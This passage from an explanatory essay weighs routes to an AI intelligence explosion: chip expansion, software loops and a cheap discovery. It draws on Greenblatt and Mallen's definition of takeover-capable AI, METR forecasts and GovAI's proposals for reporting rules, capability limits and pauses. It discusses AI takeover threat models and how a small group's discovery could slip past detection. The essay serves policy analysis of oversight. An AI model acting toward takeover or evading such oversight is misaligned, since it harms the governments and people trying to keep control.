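without any new factories. Greenblatt and Mallen don't count such a switch as a great expansion, because selling AI services could pay for it long before AI had transformed the economy. They are also unsure whether a threefold expansion by AI would draw as much attention as a tenfold one. So a developer could get many more chips without depending on the whole industry as heavily as their example suggests.

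A discovery could be the hardest to detect in advance. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI could run on one gaming graphics card, a small group could make the discovery without access to a large data centre. GovAI suggests stronger reporting rules mainly for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level. A group with an unfamiliar method might be below that level until shortly before it mattered. A threshold crossed during an ordinary training run would be easier to catch, because an independent evaluator could test the finished model before the company began using it internally, as GovAI also proposes.

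Visibility helps only while outsiders can still act on what they see. Greenblatt and Mallen first defined takeover-capable AI as AI with more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter objected that existing AI might already qualify, since a country with a monopoly on AI could eventually build something much stronger. Greenblatt then suggested that a better test is whether plausible action by governments and other known institutions within a few months could still prevent a takeover. By this test, a chip route is safer only if the warning comes while such action could still work.

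Forecasters disagree about how much society would change even in a rapid acceleration. Participants in METR's pilot study also forecast extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. The AI forecasters gave each event a median chance above 18%, while the superforecasters stayed below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would prevent such changes, so for them the route to faster AI would matter much less.

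### Would preparing for an explosion make any difference?

An economics commentator argued in November 2026 that the debate matters less than people think, because if AI can reach the point of setting off an intelligence explosion, slowing progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. The commentator argued that only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and that competition between companies and countries makes a halt unrealistic. AI safety research, on this view, would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

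The commentator also pointed out that even steady progress would make AI superhuman at most things within relatively few years. The economic effects could still be sudden, because industries tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes worth using. Electrification and computer-controlled machines each brought rapid local gains this way.

The point about steady progress is a good reason to prepare without waiting for proof of an explosion, but speed still matters. Suppose AI takes six years to go from matching experts to far surpassing them, and a government needs two years to pass a law and put it into effect. The government can respond three times, learning from each attempt. If the same progress takes six months, the government can't put even one law into effect in time.

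GovAI makes a similar point about defences that depend on the physical world. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. A slow takeoff would give factories and clinics more time to catch up. GovAI also notes that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish and would come too late if work on them began only after the explosion. The two to five years that the commentator considers a small gain could be enough to establish some of them.

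A slowdown could also continue during an explosion. GovAI suggests limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and plans that would let governments pause automated research in particular data centres. Competition is a serious obstacle to both measures because a rival who ignored the limits could pull ahead, so GovAI wants governments to develop ways to check that others comply.

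Whether such limits would work depends on the route. Restricting automated researchers' chips would slow the software loop considerably if they need many large experiments, but much less if they can replace most experiments with thought. It might have almost no effect on a discovery that needs only a few chips.
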